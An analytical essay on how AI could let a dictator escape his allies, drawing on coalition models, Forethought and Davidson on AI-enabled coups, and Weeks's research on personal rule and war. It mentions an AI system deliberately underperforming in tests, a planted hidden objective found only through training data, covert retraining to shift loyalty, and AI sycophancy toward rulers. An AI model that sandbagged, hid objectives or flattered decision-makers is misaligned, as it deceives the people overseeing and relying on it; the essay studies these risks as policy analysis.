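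On 2 December 2026 the Chinese government issued guidelines promoting AI agents in city management and encouraged local authorities to seek venture and private capital to pay for them, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026). The companies that win this business will have money and access to officials. Whether they help or threaten the leader depends on how far they can prosper without him.

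Kaire thinks they could help him. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026), an interview published in July 2026, discusses how dictators respond to new sources of wealth. He mainly studies economic liberalization, which threatens party officials and officers by enriching people outside the regime. A leader who depends on those insiders has to compensate them. Mexico's presidents, for example, cracked down on opponents they had long tolerated so that the party elite would accept reforms that threatened its influence. A leader whose insiders are weak does not have to make such concessions.

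Kaire suggests that new industries can also weaken insiders by giving the leader other allies. In China, one of Xi's closest allies heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which oversees the AI sector. The state has promoted AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined technology entrepreneurs who were more independent. If the people who get rich this way depend on Xi, they could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with the established elite. He adds, "I do not think we know yet how far that goes".

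His caution is justified. A close ally of Xi oversees the sector, which shows that Xi wants to control it, but not that its entrepreneurs would support him in a crisis. They have no troops and cannot fill the party's local offices or command its more than 100 million members. They could still be useful to Xi if their systems did work that he now needs party officials to do. For now, those officials decide whether to buy the systems, what data to enter and whether to act on the results.

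## Could co-conspirators stop a leader who is gaining control of AI?

A ruler who wants to replace his allies with AI needs their help to do it. Generals have to let robots onto their bases, ministers have to sign the contracts, and officials have to hand over their data. Allies who realize that he may soon be able to dismiss them have reason to stop him while he still needs them.

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, rates the danger as very high in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader already has most of the power. His main hope there is that other powerful people recognize the danger early and outmanoeuvre the leader. Members of a new junta should find this easier, since they still have troops of their own. But no junta has yet faced the problem, so any answer has to rest on theory and older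 power struggles.

### Small gains and decisive ones

The original work on the coalition model does not apply it to AI, so the examples below, which let AI add to a member's power, are only an illustration.

The junta whose members have powers of 3, 4 and 5 holds together because the weaker partner in any plot would be removed next. Suppose officer 5 gains control of a surveillance system and some robot guards.

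| Officer 5's power | The other two combined | Officer 5's share of the spoils |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 42% |
| 6 | 7 | 46% |
| 6.9 | 7 | 50% |
| 7.1 | 7 | 100%, because he expels the others |

If the leader's power rises by 38%, from 5 to 6.9, his share grows slightly and all three officers keep their seats. A further 3% rise makes him sole ruler. His colleagues could watch him gain power for years while losing little, and then lose their seats and their entire share at once.

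Gaining power is more dangerous for the strongest man when there is a fourth officer. In the junta of 3, 4, 5 and 7.5, he needs more than 12 to rule alone, and until then the other three can remove him. As he gains power, he also loses the partners he could still have at 7.5. Above 8 he could expel officers 3 and 5 together, so they can't safely join him, and above 9 neither can officers 4 and 5. Between 9 and 12 nobody can trust him enough to join him, but he still can't rule alone, so he would want to get past 12 before the others could react.

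### The ally with nothing to gain

In the earlier junta of three, officer 5 has reached 6 and is still gaining. Officers 3 and 4 have 7 between them, enough to remove him, but officer 4 would then expel officer 3. Officer 3 therefore loses his place whether or not he helps, and helping may bring his removal forward. If officer 5 needs another year to pass 7, officer 3 can collect nearly a quarter of the spoils for that year by not helping.

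Officer 4 can promise to treat officer 3 well, but nobody can enforce the promise. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) that a group of two almost never lasts under majority rule. The exception is a pair of exactly equal strength. Officer 4 could try to make them equal by giving officer 3 a regiment, but they would have to agree on how much strength a regiment added. Officer 3 might still help if he expected officer 4 to retire him on a pension and officer 5 to have him shot.

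He has a much better reason to block the AI than to remove the leader. If he and officer 4 can keep officer 5's power below 7, all three stay in office. A limit on the leader's AI could therefore win support from people who would refuse to join a coup. They would need a way to enforce it without a coup, such as withholding bases, data or money.

Allies who want to remove the leader must still find each other. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) treats coups as a problem of coordination under uncertainty. Its model separates the desire for a coup, the strength of the regime, and the quality of the plotters' information. AI could strengthen the regime, while surveillance could make it riskier for plotters to learn who would join them.

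Automation could also take away one of the plotters' best methods. On AXRP, Davidson discussed *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They may call the senior commanders together, announce that all of them support the coup, and count on nobody objecting. Robots that only followed the leader's orders would not change sides because of a meeting or a radio broadcast.

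Davidson suggests that a leader could need the loyalty of only a tenth of the army if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis. Forethought cites De Bruin's figures on successful coups by small forces. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. A leader's allies might therefore have to act while most of the army is still human.

### Would allies strike first?

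In Sudduth's model, officers tolerate a purge when they are weak now but expect to recover. AI could make their weakness permanent. Officers in the model who expect to grow weaker launch a coup at once, even if the dictator has not purged anyone.

Suppose officers plotting a coup against their leader would have a 20% chance of succeeding today and, without AI, a 50% chance next year. They would wait. If a robot guard will instead cut next year's chance to 10%, and they don't expect their chances to improve after that, they gain nothing by waiting. A leader who announced a robot guard in his first month might therefore lose the brief safety that usually follows a successful coup.

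However, officers with a 20% chance may submit anyway. In the model, plotters who fail get no share of the state's resources but suffer no further punishment, whereas real plotters often die. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a coup in 1969 and later dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, launched a coup in 1971, but other officers refused to join him, and Nimeiry's side executed him. In the example above, if a successful coup is worth 80% of the state's resources, striking now gains officers only 8% more of those resources, on average, than waiting. They would hold back if they considered the punishment for failure as bad as losing 10% of the resources.

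Stronger officers are more likely to act, unless the leader can offer them enough to wait. His ability to do so depends on how fast they are losing power. Sudduth, citing the political scientist Robert Powell, notes the established result that bargaining breaks down when a large amount of power shifts quickly, even if everyone knows all the facts.

For example, say a state has the same income each year for ten years. A coup would destroy 20% of that income, and the officers have a 40% chance of success today, so a coup is worth 3.2 years of income to them. The AI system will reduce their chance to 13%.

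| How their chance falls | What the leader must pay in the first year | Can he afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| To 13% within a year | 2.26 years of income | No |
| By 3 points a year, reaching 13% in the tenth year | 0.54 years of income | Yes, and later payments are smaller |

The officers end up equally weak whether the leader gains control slowly or quickly. If he moves slowly, they accept a good income each year and never have a better moment to rebel. He is safest if he moves slowly enough to keep buying their consent, or so quickly that they have no time to respond. He is in danger if his pace gives them a few months' warning.

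### Speed, secrecy and the first day

Allies who track only how many robots a leader has could miss the most important change, which is a change in who the robots obey. Robots take months to build and deliver, and generals would see them arrive, but permissions can change in minutes. A junta might spend three years installing a robot guard that obeys all its members, and one of them could then send an update overnight that makes it obey him alone.

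The software could also improve very quickly. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three recent years did. Most juntas would buy such systems rather than build them, so the improvement would reach them later, but it could still reach every machine at once.

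A leader can hide some of this. Forethought describes how a head of state or senior officer could abuse military procurement to build a personal guard, and how an AI system could deliberately do badly in tests so that others underestimate it. Davidson thinks a head of state may not need secrecy, because he can openly demand the machines' obedience as commander-in-chief. The chairman of a junta could do the same if he held that title, as Gaddafi did. Secrecy is also risky, because allies who can't tell how strong he has become may overthrow him over a guard he bought only to protect against outsiders.

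The outcome also depends on who has access to the state's AI when the group seizes power. Suppose control of that AI is worth 3 to whoever holds it.

| Who controls the AI | Resulting powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody alone | 3, 4, 5 | All three stay |
| Officer 3 | 6, 4, 5 | All three stay |
| Officer 4 | 3, 7, 5 | All three stay |
| Officer 5 | 3, 4, 8 | Officer 5 rules alone |

Officer 5 becomes sole ruler once access is worth more than 2, officer 4 once it is worth more than 4, and officer 3 once it is worth more than 6. Cautious plotters might therefore give the job to their weakest member. This would give them more time, but if the job kept growing in importance, they would be repeating the mistake of Stalin's colleagues. They would also have to watch the technical staff. Davidson thinks that the people who buy and set up military AI are better placed to change its loyalty than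 the officers who command it in the field.

### What allies could demand

Allies could make shared control of the AI a condition of their support. Forethought proposes several safeguards that allies could demand. It designed them mainly for democracies, where courts and legislatures can help enforce them, but thinks many of the principles apply elsewhere. A junta's members have just broken the law to take power and may have closed the courts, so they would have to enforce any agreement themselves.

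| Demand | How it could fail in a junta | Chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Several members must approve major orders | The leader threatens a keyholder, or a technician removes the check | Moderate |
| Each member commands separate machines | One software update reaches all of them | Best, if each member also has his own technicians |
| Different suppliers provide the AI | The leader gives all the new contracts to one of them | Moderate |
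| Each member's engineers audit the AI | They find a problem but can't stop the leader using the system | Poor without another safeguard |
| The AI refuses unlawful orders | The junta rewrites the law, or someone retrains the AI | Poor |

The number of keys needed to command the robots affects whether junta members will plot against each other. Suppose the robots are the strongest force in the country and obey any two of the junta's three members acting together. Two members could use them to remove the third. Normally the weaker of the two would refuse, for fear of being next. But the robots would then need both remaining keys, so the stronger member could not use them against the weaker one. This protection makes the weaker member more willing to join the plot.

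Requiring all three keys solves that problem but makes the robots less useful in an emergency. If the junta can reach each member 90% of the time, it can get two approvals 97% of the time but all three only 73% of the time. The leader would probably ask for the power to act alone in a crisis, and colleagues who feared a counter-coup might agree, even though he could later use the same power against them.

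Separate commands are more robust because they do not depend on the leader's permission. Forethought suggests keeping the normal chain of command, with each lower-ranking officer controlling a small group of machines. A navy could still refuse a leader, as Chile's did in 1988, if it had its own robots, codes and engineers, but not if it relied on the army for its software.

Using AI from two suppliers could give a leader's allies a veto over his robot forces without giving them an army of their own. Davidson describes a robot that one company's AI controls and another company's AI can shut down. The leader could command the robots while his allies held the power to stop them. He might accept this more readily than a rival force, because his allies couldn't use the shutdown power to attack him.

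Audits would help allies decide when to act. Forethought describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden objective in an AI model. Teams that could see the training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Each ally would therefore need access to the training data. Allies could also keep a fingerprint of the approved model, a short code calculated from its files that changes if anyone alters them. Comparing fingerprints would expose changes, but it would not show whether the approved model already had a hidden objective. The leader could also run a different model when nobody was checking.

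An AI system that obeyed the old constitution would be useless to a junta that had just overthrown it, so the junta would have to retrain the system. Whoever could do that could later retrain it to serve one man. A narrower rule might work better, such as forbidding the system to use force against a junta member unless all the others agree. But the leader could falsely tell the system that the member had resigned. Forethought warns that AI systems will usually know less about a situation than people do and be easier to fool.

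Allies have the best chance of getting these terms before the coup, when the future leader needs them most and may not yet know he will lead. Forethought argues that people who don't know who will end up with power all have reason to limit it. It also expects some leaders to seize more power only if an easy chance appears, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent some attempts. But plotters seldom plan far enough ahead to agree on such terms.

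### AI in the hands of rivals

So far only one person has gained from AI at a time, but cheap AI could strengthen every member of the junta. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, suppose officer 5 gains g from it and each of the others gains h. He rules alone only if

5 + g > (3 + h) + (4 + h), or g > 2 + 2h

The leader needs to gain more than 2 to become sole ruler if the others gain nothing, but more than 6 if each of them gains 2. Widely available AI would therefore help preserve the junta if the gains were fairly even. If officer 4 alone gained more than 4, he would become sole ruler instead.

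Rivals could use AI to plan a coup, watch the leader's purchases or break into his systems. In one of Forethought's scenarios, senior officers with access to the best hacking tools take over the AI adviser that most of the military uses. They then use it to tell everyone that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded, as Singh's plotters do with a meeting.

A rival with an AI model as good as the leader's would still have less power. Davidson points out that other people can't load their own AI onto robots that the government controls, and that an AI adviser has no legal authority to give orders. Rivals would gain more from AI in offices where people still made the decisions and could use whatever AI they liked. The leader might also keep the strongest models for himself, leaving his colleagues with weaker AI to help them plan against him.

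Replacing people with machines would give those rivals people to recruit. Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it will leave more of their citizens redundant and discontented. Dismissed officers would be especially useful to a plotter, since some would know how the leader's guard worked and which of its technicians had doubts.

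## What does one-person rule do to wars, policy and lives?

Argentina's junta seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and lost them to British forces in June. Within days, fellow officers forced out the president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, who later went to prison. Saddam Hussein seized Kuwait in August 1990 and suffered a far heavier defeat the following February, but he ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Much of the research on the effects of personal rule starts from this difference, since a leader whom nobody can remove may keep his job after a terrible mistake.

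### Who starts wars, and who loses them?

The political scientist Jessica Weeks sorts dictatorships by whether insiders can remove the leader and whether civilians or officers hold power. If insiders can remove the leader, she calls a civilian regime a "machine" and a military one a "junta". Leaders they cannot remove are "bosses" if they are civilians, such as Stalin and Saddam, and "strongmen" if they come from the military.

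*Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks, 2012) compares how often each type started military disputes, which include threats as well as the use of force. Her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) also covers who wins wars and what happens to the losers. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016) summarizes and criticizes her results.

| Type of regime | Starting disputes | Losing wars | Leader's risk of removal after a defeat |
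|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | About as often as democracies | About as often as democracies | High |
| Junta | More often | No clear difference | High |
| Boss | More often | More often | Low |
| Strongman | Most often | More often | Low |

Both the extra disputes and the extra defeats make sense if personal rulers have less to lose. Let G be what a leader gains by winning a war, L what he personally loses by being defeated, and p his chance of winning. War is worth the risk to him when

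p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

Suppose winning a war is worth 5. A leader whose colleagues would remove him after a defeat might lose 15, so he needs a 75% chance of victory for war to be worthwhile. A leader who would probably stay in office might lose only 3, so he needs a 38% chance. The second leader will start more wars and lose more of them. Weeks told On Wisconsin, a university magazine, that leaders of machines avoid wars they can't win because other top people in the regime could oust them.

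Weeks also thinks personal rulers are unusual people. Someone who has seized power and then defeated his own allies has taken big risks and won, so he may expect to win again. She and Jeff Colgan argue in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2014) that revolutions lead to wars partly by changing a country's domestic politics. It is hard to separate the effect of a leader's boldness from the effect of his colleagues losing the power to object. If bold leaders both crush their colleagues and attack their neighbours, some might have attacked even if their colleagues had kept that power.

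### Is impunity really the cause?

Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers, argues that fear of punishment can also cause wars. A leader who expects his colleagues to overthrow him anyway may go to war in the hope that victory will save him. Galtieri had reason to worry, because about 38% of the South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982 did so irregularly, and 76% of those suffered exile, prison or death. Only about 10% of those who left by regular means did. The navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, had backed Galtieri for the presidency on condition that he act on the Falklands, so on this reading a powerful colleague pushed Galtieri into the war.

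Personal rulers may not be as safe as the table suggests. They are less likely to lose office after a defeat, but those who do tend to fare worse. Suppose a junta's leader has a 50% chance of removal after a lost war and, if removed, a 10% chance of prison, exile or death. For a strongman, those chances might be 15% and 70%. His overall risk of prison, exile or death after a lost war would be about 11%, compared with 5% for the junta's leader. Weeks's explanation therefore works best for leaders who care more about staying in power than about what happens to them afterwards.

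The results for juntas are fragile because Weeks counts only eight wars fought by juntas, three of them defeats. Imperial Japan fought four of the eight, and she records only the Pacific War as a Japanese defeat. Another reviewer, Alex Weisiger, points out that a researcher could reasonably count Japan's war in China and its border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan as defeats too. That would raise the juntas' share of lost wars from 38% to 63%, close to the share for personal rulers.

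Her four types also cover only about 41% of the years of authoritarian rule in her data. The rest belong to monarchies, Iran and other stable regimes outside the scheme, or to new and unstable regimes. This last group matters for studying how juntas shrink, because much of the shrinking happens in the first years after a seizure.

Alexander Downes objects that Weeks assumes civilian leaders in machines control their armies, when many don't. Soldiers carried out 260 of 501 irregular removals of leaders in one dataset, and juntas are the rarest of Weeks's types, so many civilian leaders must have had soldiers to fear. In 1931, Japan's army in Manchuria started a war in defiance of the prime minister's orders.

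Dangerous surroundings might produce both strongmen and wars, though Weisiger finds Weeks's case against this explanation reasonable. The coding may also be wrong, because experts judge whether a leader's committee was a rubber stamp, often years later, when they already know how his rule turned out. After the disaster in Kuwait, they could easily remember Saddam's colleagues as powerless, even if one or two had some influence before it.

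The finding that machines start disputes no more often than democracies is more robust. Weisiger's preliminary check suggested that it comes mainly from non-communist machines, such as Mexico and Tanzania. Communist ideology could otherwise have explained the finding, since communist states make up over 60% of the machines and could have been cautious because they expected history to favour them.

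### The invasion of Kuwait

Iraq came out of its war with Iran in 1988 owing tens of billions of dollars, including large sums to Kuwait. Saddam accused Kuwait of pushing down the oil price by pumping more than its quota and of taking oil from a field that crossed the border. In July 1990 he moved troops to the frontier. The US ambassador told him that her government had no opinion on Arab border disputes, which he may have taken as a sign that the United States would not fight.

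Saddam Hussein planned the invasion of Kuwait with a very small group. The Republican Guard, which relatives and trusted officers controlled, crossed the border on 2 August 1990 and took Kuwait City within about a day. The army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, later said he learned of the invasion only after it had begun. He was responsible for defending Iraq against a counter-attack, but had no chance to advise beforehand on whether he could do it.

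Saddam's advisers also had good reason to keep quiet. In 1982, during the war with Iran, the regime executed the health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim. The official charge concerned faulty medicine, but many Iraqis believed that he had suggested Saddam step down temporarily to help end the war. True or not, the story would make an official who had heard it hesitate to criticize an invasion.

The adviser's choice resembles the leader's. Let q be the chance that speaking up changes the ruler's mind, b the benefit to the adviser if it does, and c the punishment if it only gives offence. He speaks when

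q × b > (1 − q) × c

If persuading the dictator is worth 2 to an adviser and the worst he faces is losing his post, a harm of 1, he will speak if his chance of success is more than one in three. If he might go to prison or die, a harm of 10, he needs to be more than 83% sure. Few advisers are that sure, so most will keep their doubts to themselves. Each one's silence then makes the others less confident that anyone would support them.

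Fear explains the planning of the invasion better than it explains Iraq's refusal to leave Kuwait over the next five months. By late 1990 the United States and its allies had openly sent hundreds of thousands of troops to Saudi Arabia, and the UN Security Council had set 15 January 1991 as the deadline for Iraq to leave. Khazraji says he warned Saddam that Iraq would lose, but nobody who agreed could overrule Saddam, who replaced Khazraji before the fighting started.

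Air attacks began on 17 January, and the ground war in late February lasted about 100 hours. In March, rebellions broke out across southern and northern Iraq, and the surviving Republican Guard units crushed them, killing tens of thousands of people. Most of the people who suffered for the mistaken invasion had no part in the decision, and Iraq went on paying compensation for it until 2022, a total of $52.4 billion.

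The decision looks more foolish now than it did in July 1990, when a quick seizure that the world would grudgingly accept seemed possible. Argentina's officers reasoned in much the same way about the Falklands. Weisiger notes that Britain had privately been willing to give up the islands if the islanders agreed, and that retaking them meant landing troops thousands of miles from home. The junta discussed its plans in council and still misjudged Britain's response, so colleagues with real power don't guarantee good judgement, though in Argentina they did remove the leader afterwards.

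After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some commentators expected the war's toll to bring down Vladimir Putin. *Why Putin is Losing*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, cites Weeks and Colgan, who thought his control of the security services and Russia's oil made him stronger than other dictators in his position. He even survived a mutiny by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin in June 2023.

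### Do purges make war more or less likely?

A purge removes officers who could punish a leader for a failed war, which should make him more willing to go to war. But it also removes experienced commanders and, like other kinds of coup-proofing, can leave the army less fit to fight. If the leader recognizes this weakness, it should make him more cautious.

The earlier formula shows how the two effects can combine. Before a purge, a leader who would gain 5 from victory and lose 15 from defeat needs a 75% chance of winning. He has 60%, so he stays at peace. A purge cuts his loss from defeat to 3 and his chance of winning to 40%. He now needs only 38%, so he goes to war, even though his army is worse. If the purge had cut his chance of winning to 30%, he should have stayed at peace, but he would still fight if his frightened new generals assured him that the chance was still 60%.

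Stalin had much of the Red Army's high command shot in 1937 and 1938, and he invaded Finland in November 1939. Weeks treats the invasion as a gamble that a leader with more to fear from his colleagues would have avoided. About 127,000 Soviet soldiers died, compared with roughly 26,000 Finns, though Stalin did win territory. The purge was only one reason for the Soviet losses. Soviet planners also expected a quick victory, and the Finns fought from prepared positions in a severe winter.

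Egypt in 1967 shows the danger of leaving a rival in command. President Gamal Abdel Nasser was competing for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Downes, drawing on research by Risa Brooks, describes how Amer blocked Nasser's attempts to control appointments and sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him. Egypt's intelligence agencies were so busy watching Nasser and his allies that they learned little about Israel's army. Nasser purged his rivals only after Israel had won. A purge years earlier might have given him better information and stopped the army from pushing him towards war.

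In 2016 Dan Reiter, who introduced the reviews of Weeks's book, reasoned that China was unlikely to start a dangerous dispute over Taiwan if it was a machine, as she classified it. Since then, Xi Jinping has abolished the presidential term limit and removed most of the top generals, so Weeks's theory is now much less reassuring. New commanders who owe their posts to Xi may be less willing to tell him that an invasion would fail, but they may also need years to prepare one.

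### Nuclear weapons

*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argues that nuclear weapons appeal to personal rulers because a dictator who fears his own army may want a weapon that doesn't depend on it. Scientists, who command no troops, do the development work, and the finished weapon can deter a foreign attack. Such a ruler also has fewer colleagues who could object to the cost or to international sanctions.

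A 2012 draft by Way and Weeks tests the argument on the years 1946 to 2009. It uses two sets of dates because historians disagree about when some nuclear programmes began.

| | First set of dates | Second set of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which personalist regimes pursued the weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
| Years in which other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes compared with others, after adjustments | 5.0 times as high | 6.1 times as high |

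Part of the gap could come from incompetence, because a badly run programme spends more years pursuing a bomb. Libya's ran from 1970 to 2003 without producing one. So Way and Weeks also looked at programme starts alone. Among regimes without a programme, personalist ones were about 2.5 times as likely as others to begin one in a given year. But this estimate is much less certain, because the first set of dates contains only 17 starts and the second 15.

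Way and Weeks deliberately leave a country's past conflicts out of their main calculations, because if personal rule causes wars, and wars make leaders want nuclear weapons, adjusting for wars would hide part of the effect of personal rule. Similarly, economists who adjust for occupation when studying how education affects pay would miss the gains that come from education helping people get better-paid jobs. When Way and Weeks added measures of conflict as a check, the link between personal rule and the pursuit of nuclear weapons remained.

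They also suggest that many of these rulers are narcissists who want nuclear weapons for prestige. This is the weakest part of the argument, because psychologists diagnosed men like Muammar Gaddafi from a distance, after their nuclear ambitions were already known.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the nuclear programmes in Iraq and Libya, writes in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that personal rulers are less likely to succeed in building the weapons. She found that these regimes were often chaotic on the inside. In War on the Rocks, she explains that such rulers weaken state institutions to protect themselves and then find those institutions too disorganized for a project of this size.

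### Growth, famine and repression

Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu find that personalist autocracies have grown more slowly than autocracies with stronger institutions. Poor countries may be easier for one person to take over, so some of the slow growth could have started before personalist rule.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so any change in economic growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. Growth shifted after the deaths of autocrats, especially those who had faced few constraints, but not clearly after the deaths of democratic leaders. Some successors did better and others worse, so people's incomes under personal rule depend heavily on who the ruler is.

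Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward shows how deadly it can be when officials are afraid to contradict a ruler. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter to the other leaders, dismissed Peng and launched a drive against officials with similar doubts. Local officials had already been greatly exaggerating their harvests, and reporting the truth now became more dangerous. The state went on taking grain from villages that had none to spare. The famine, which was worst in 1960, killed tens of millions of people by most estimates.

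Repression also tends to rise as power narrows. In *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor, Wright and colleagues used the yearly personalism index and found more abuses where leaders had gathered more power. Because the index changes from year to year, they could compare the same country at different times as well as compare different countries.

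A small part of this link is built into the index, because one of its eight questions is whether the leader jails or kills officers without a fair trial. A threat to the regime could also lead to both more personal power and more repression. For example, a leader who has just survived a coup attempt may take over the security police and arrest hundreds of people in the same month, without either causing the other.

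### How personal rule ends

Personalist regimes are especially prone to violent overthrow, and Geddes, Wright and Frantz have found that they are also less likely than other regimes to give way to democracy when they fall. A party or an officer corps can negotiate its way out of power and expect to survive, but a ruler who has destroyed every independent body has nobody who could guarantee his safety after he steps down. His opponents also have no working institutions to take over.

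Libya fits this pattern well. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October 2011, and by 2014 rival governments were fighting each other. But NATO aircraft had helped the rebels, and an American invasion had brought down Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Some of the disorder in both countries came from how foreigners intervened and what they did next, so personal rule was not the only cause.

A ruler's death in office seldom brings democracy. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) counts 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92% of those cases. Even in personalist regimes, insiders usually have strong reasons to agree on a successor quickly.

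### Would an AI adviser tell a ruler the truth?

An AI system has no family to protect and no career to lose, so it might give the warnings that frightened ministers hold back.

AI models often flatter people, partly because developers train them on ratings from users who like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

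The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This is worrying for rulers, who can choose their advisers and dismiss any who irritate them.

Knowing about the flattery may not be enough protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) models a perfectly rational user whose chatbot tends to support whatever he already thinks. The user can still become confident in something false, even when he knows the chatbot might be flattering him. This can also happen when the chatbot says only true things, because it can choose which facts to mention.

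No study has tested how AI advice affects rulers. Cheng's participants were ordinary people talking about quarrels, and the 2026 result comes from a mathematical model. A head of state has other sources of advice and much more at stake. He may be more used to flattery than most people, which could make him better at spotting it or more dependent on it.

Even an AI system that usually gave sound advice could mislead a ruler who was looking for permission. Suppose its advice on an invasion varies with how he words the question, and it advises against invading 80% of the time. If he asks in ten different ways and the answers are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one supports invading. In practice the answers would be related, so the chance would be lower, but he could also switch to another system. A human adviser would at least remember having already advised against the invasion.

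The fear of giving bad news could also move from the ministers to the engineers. If the system predicts that the ruler's war plan will fail, he may blame the people who maintain the system. They could protect themselves by adjusting it to produce more hopeful forecasts. He would then trust those forecasts more than a general's, because he would think a machine had no reason to please him.

A ruler who wanted to hear objections could have one AI system argue for a plan and another against it, and let his ministers question both. This would have helped Saddam in July 1990, when he was guessing how Washington would react. It would probably have made less difference by December, when his former chief of staff had already told him he would lose. An AI adviser could only have repeated that warning, whereas Galtieri's colleagues could remove him for his mistake.
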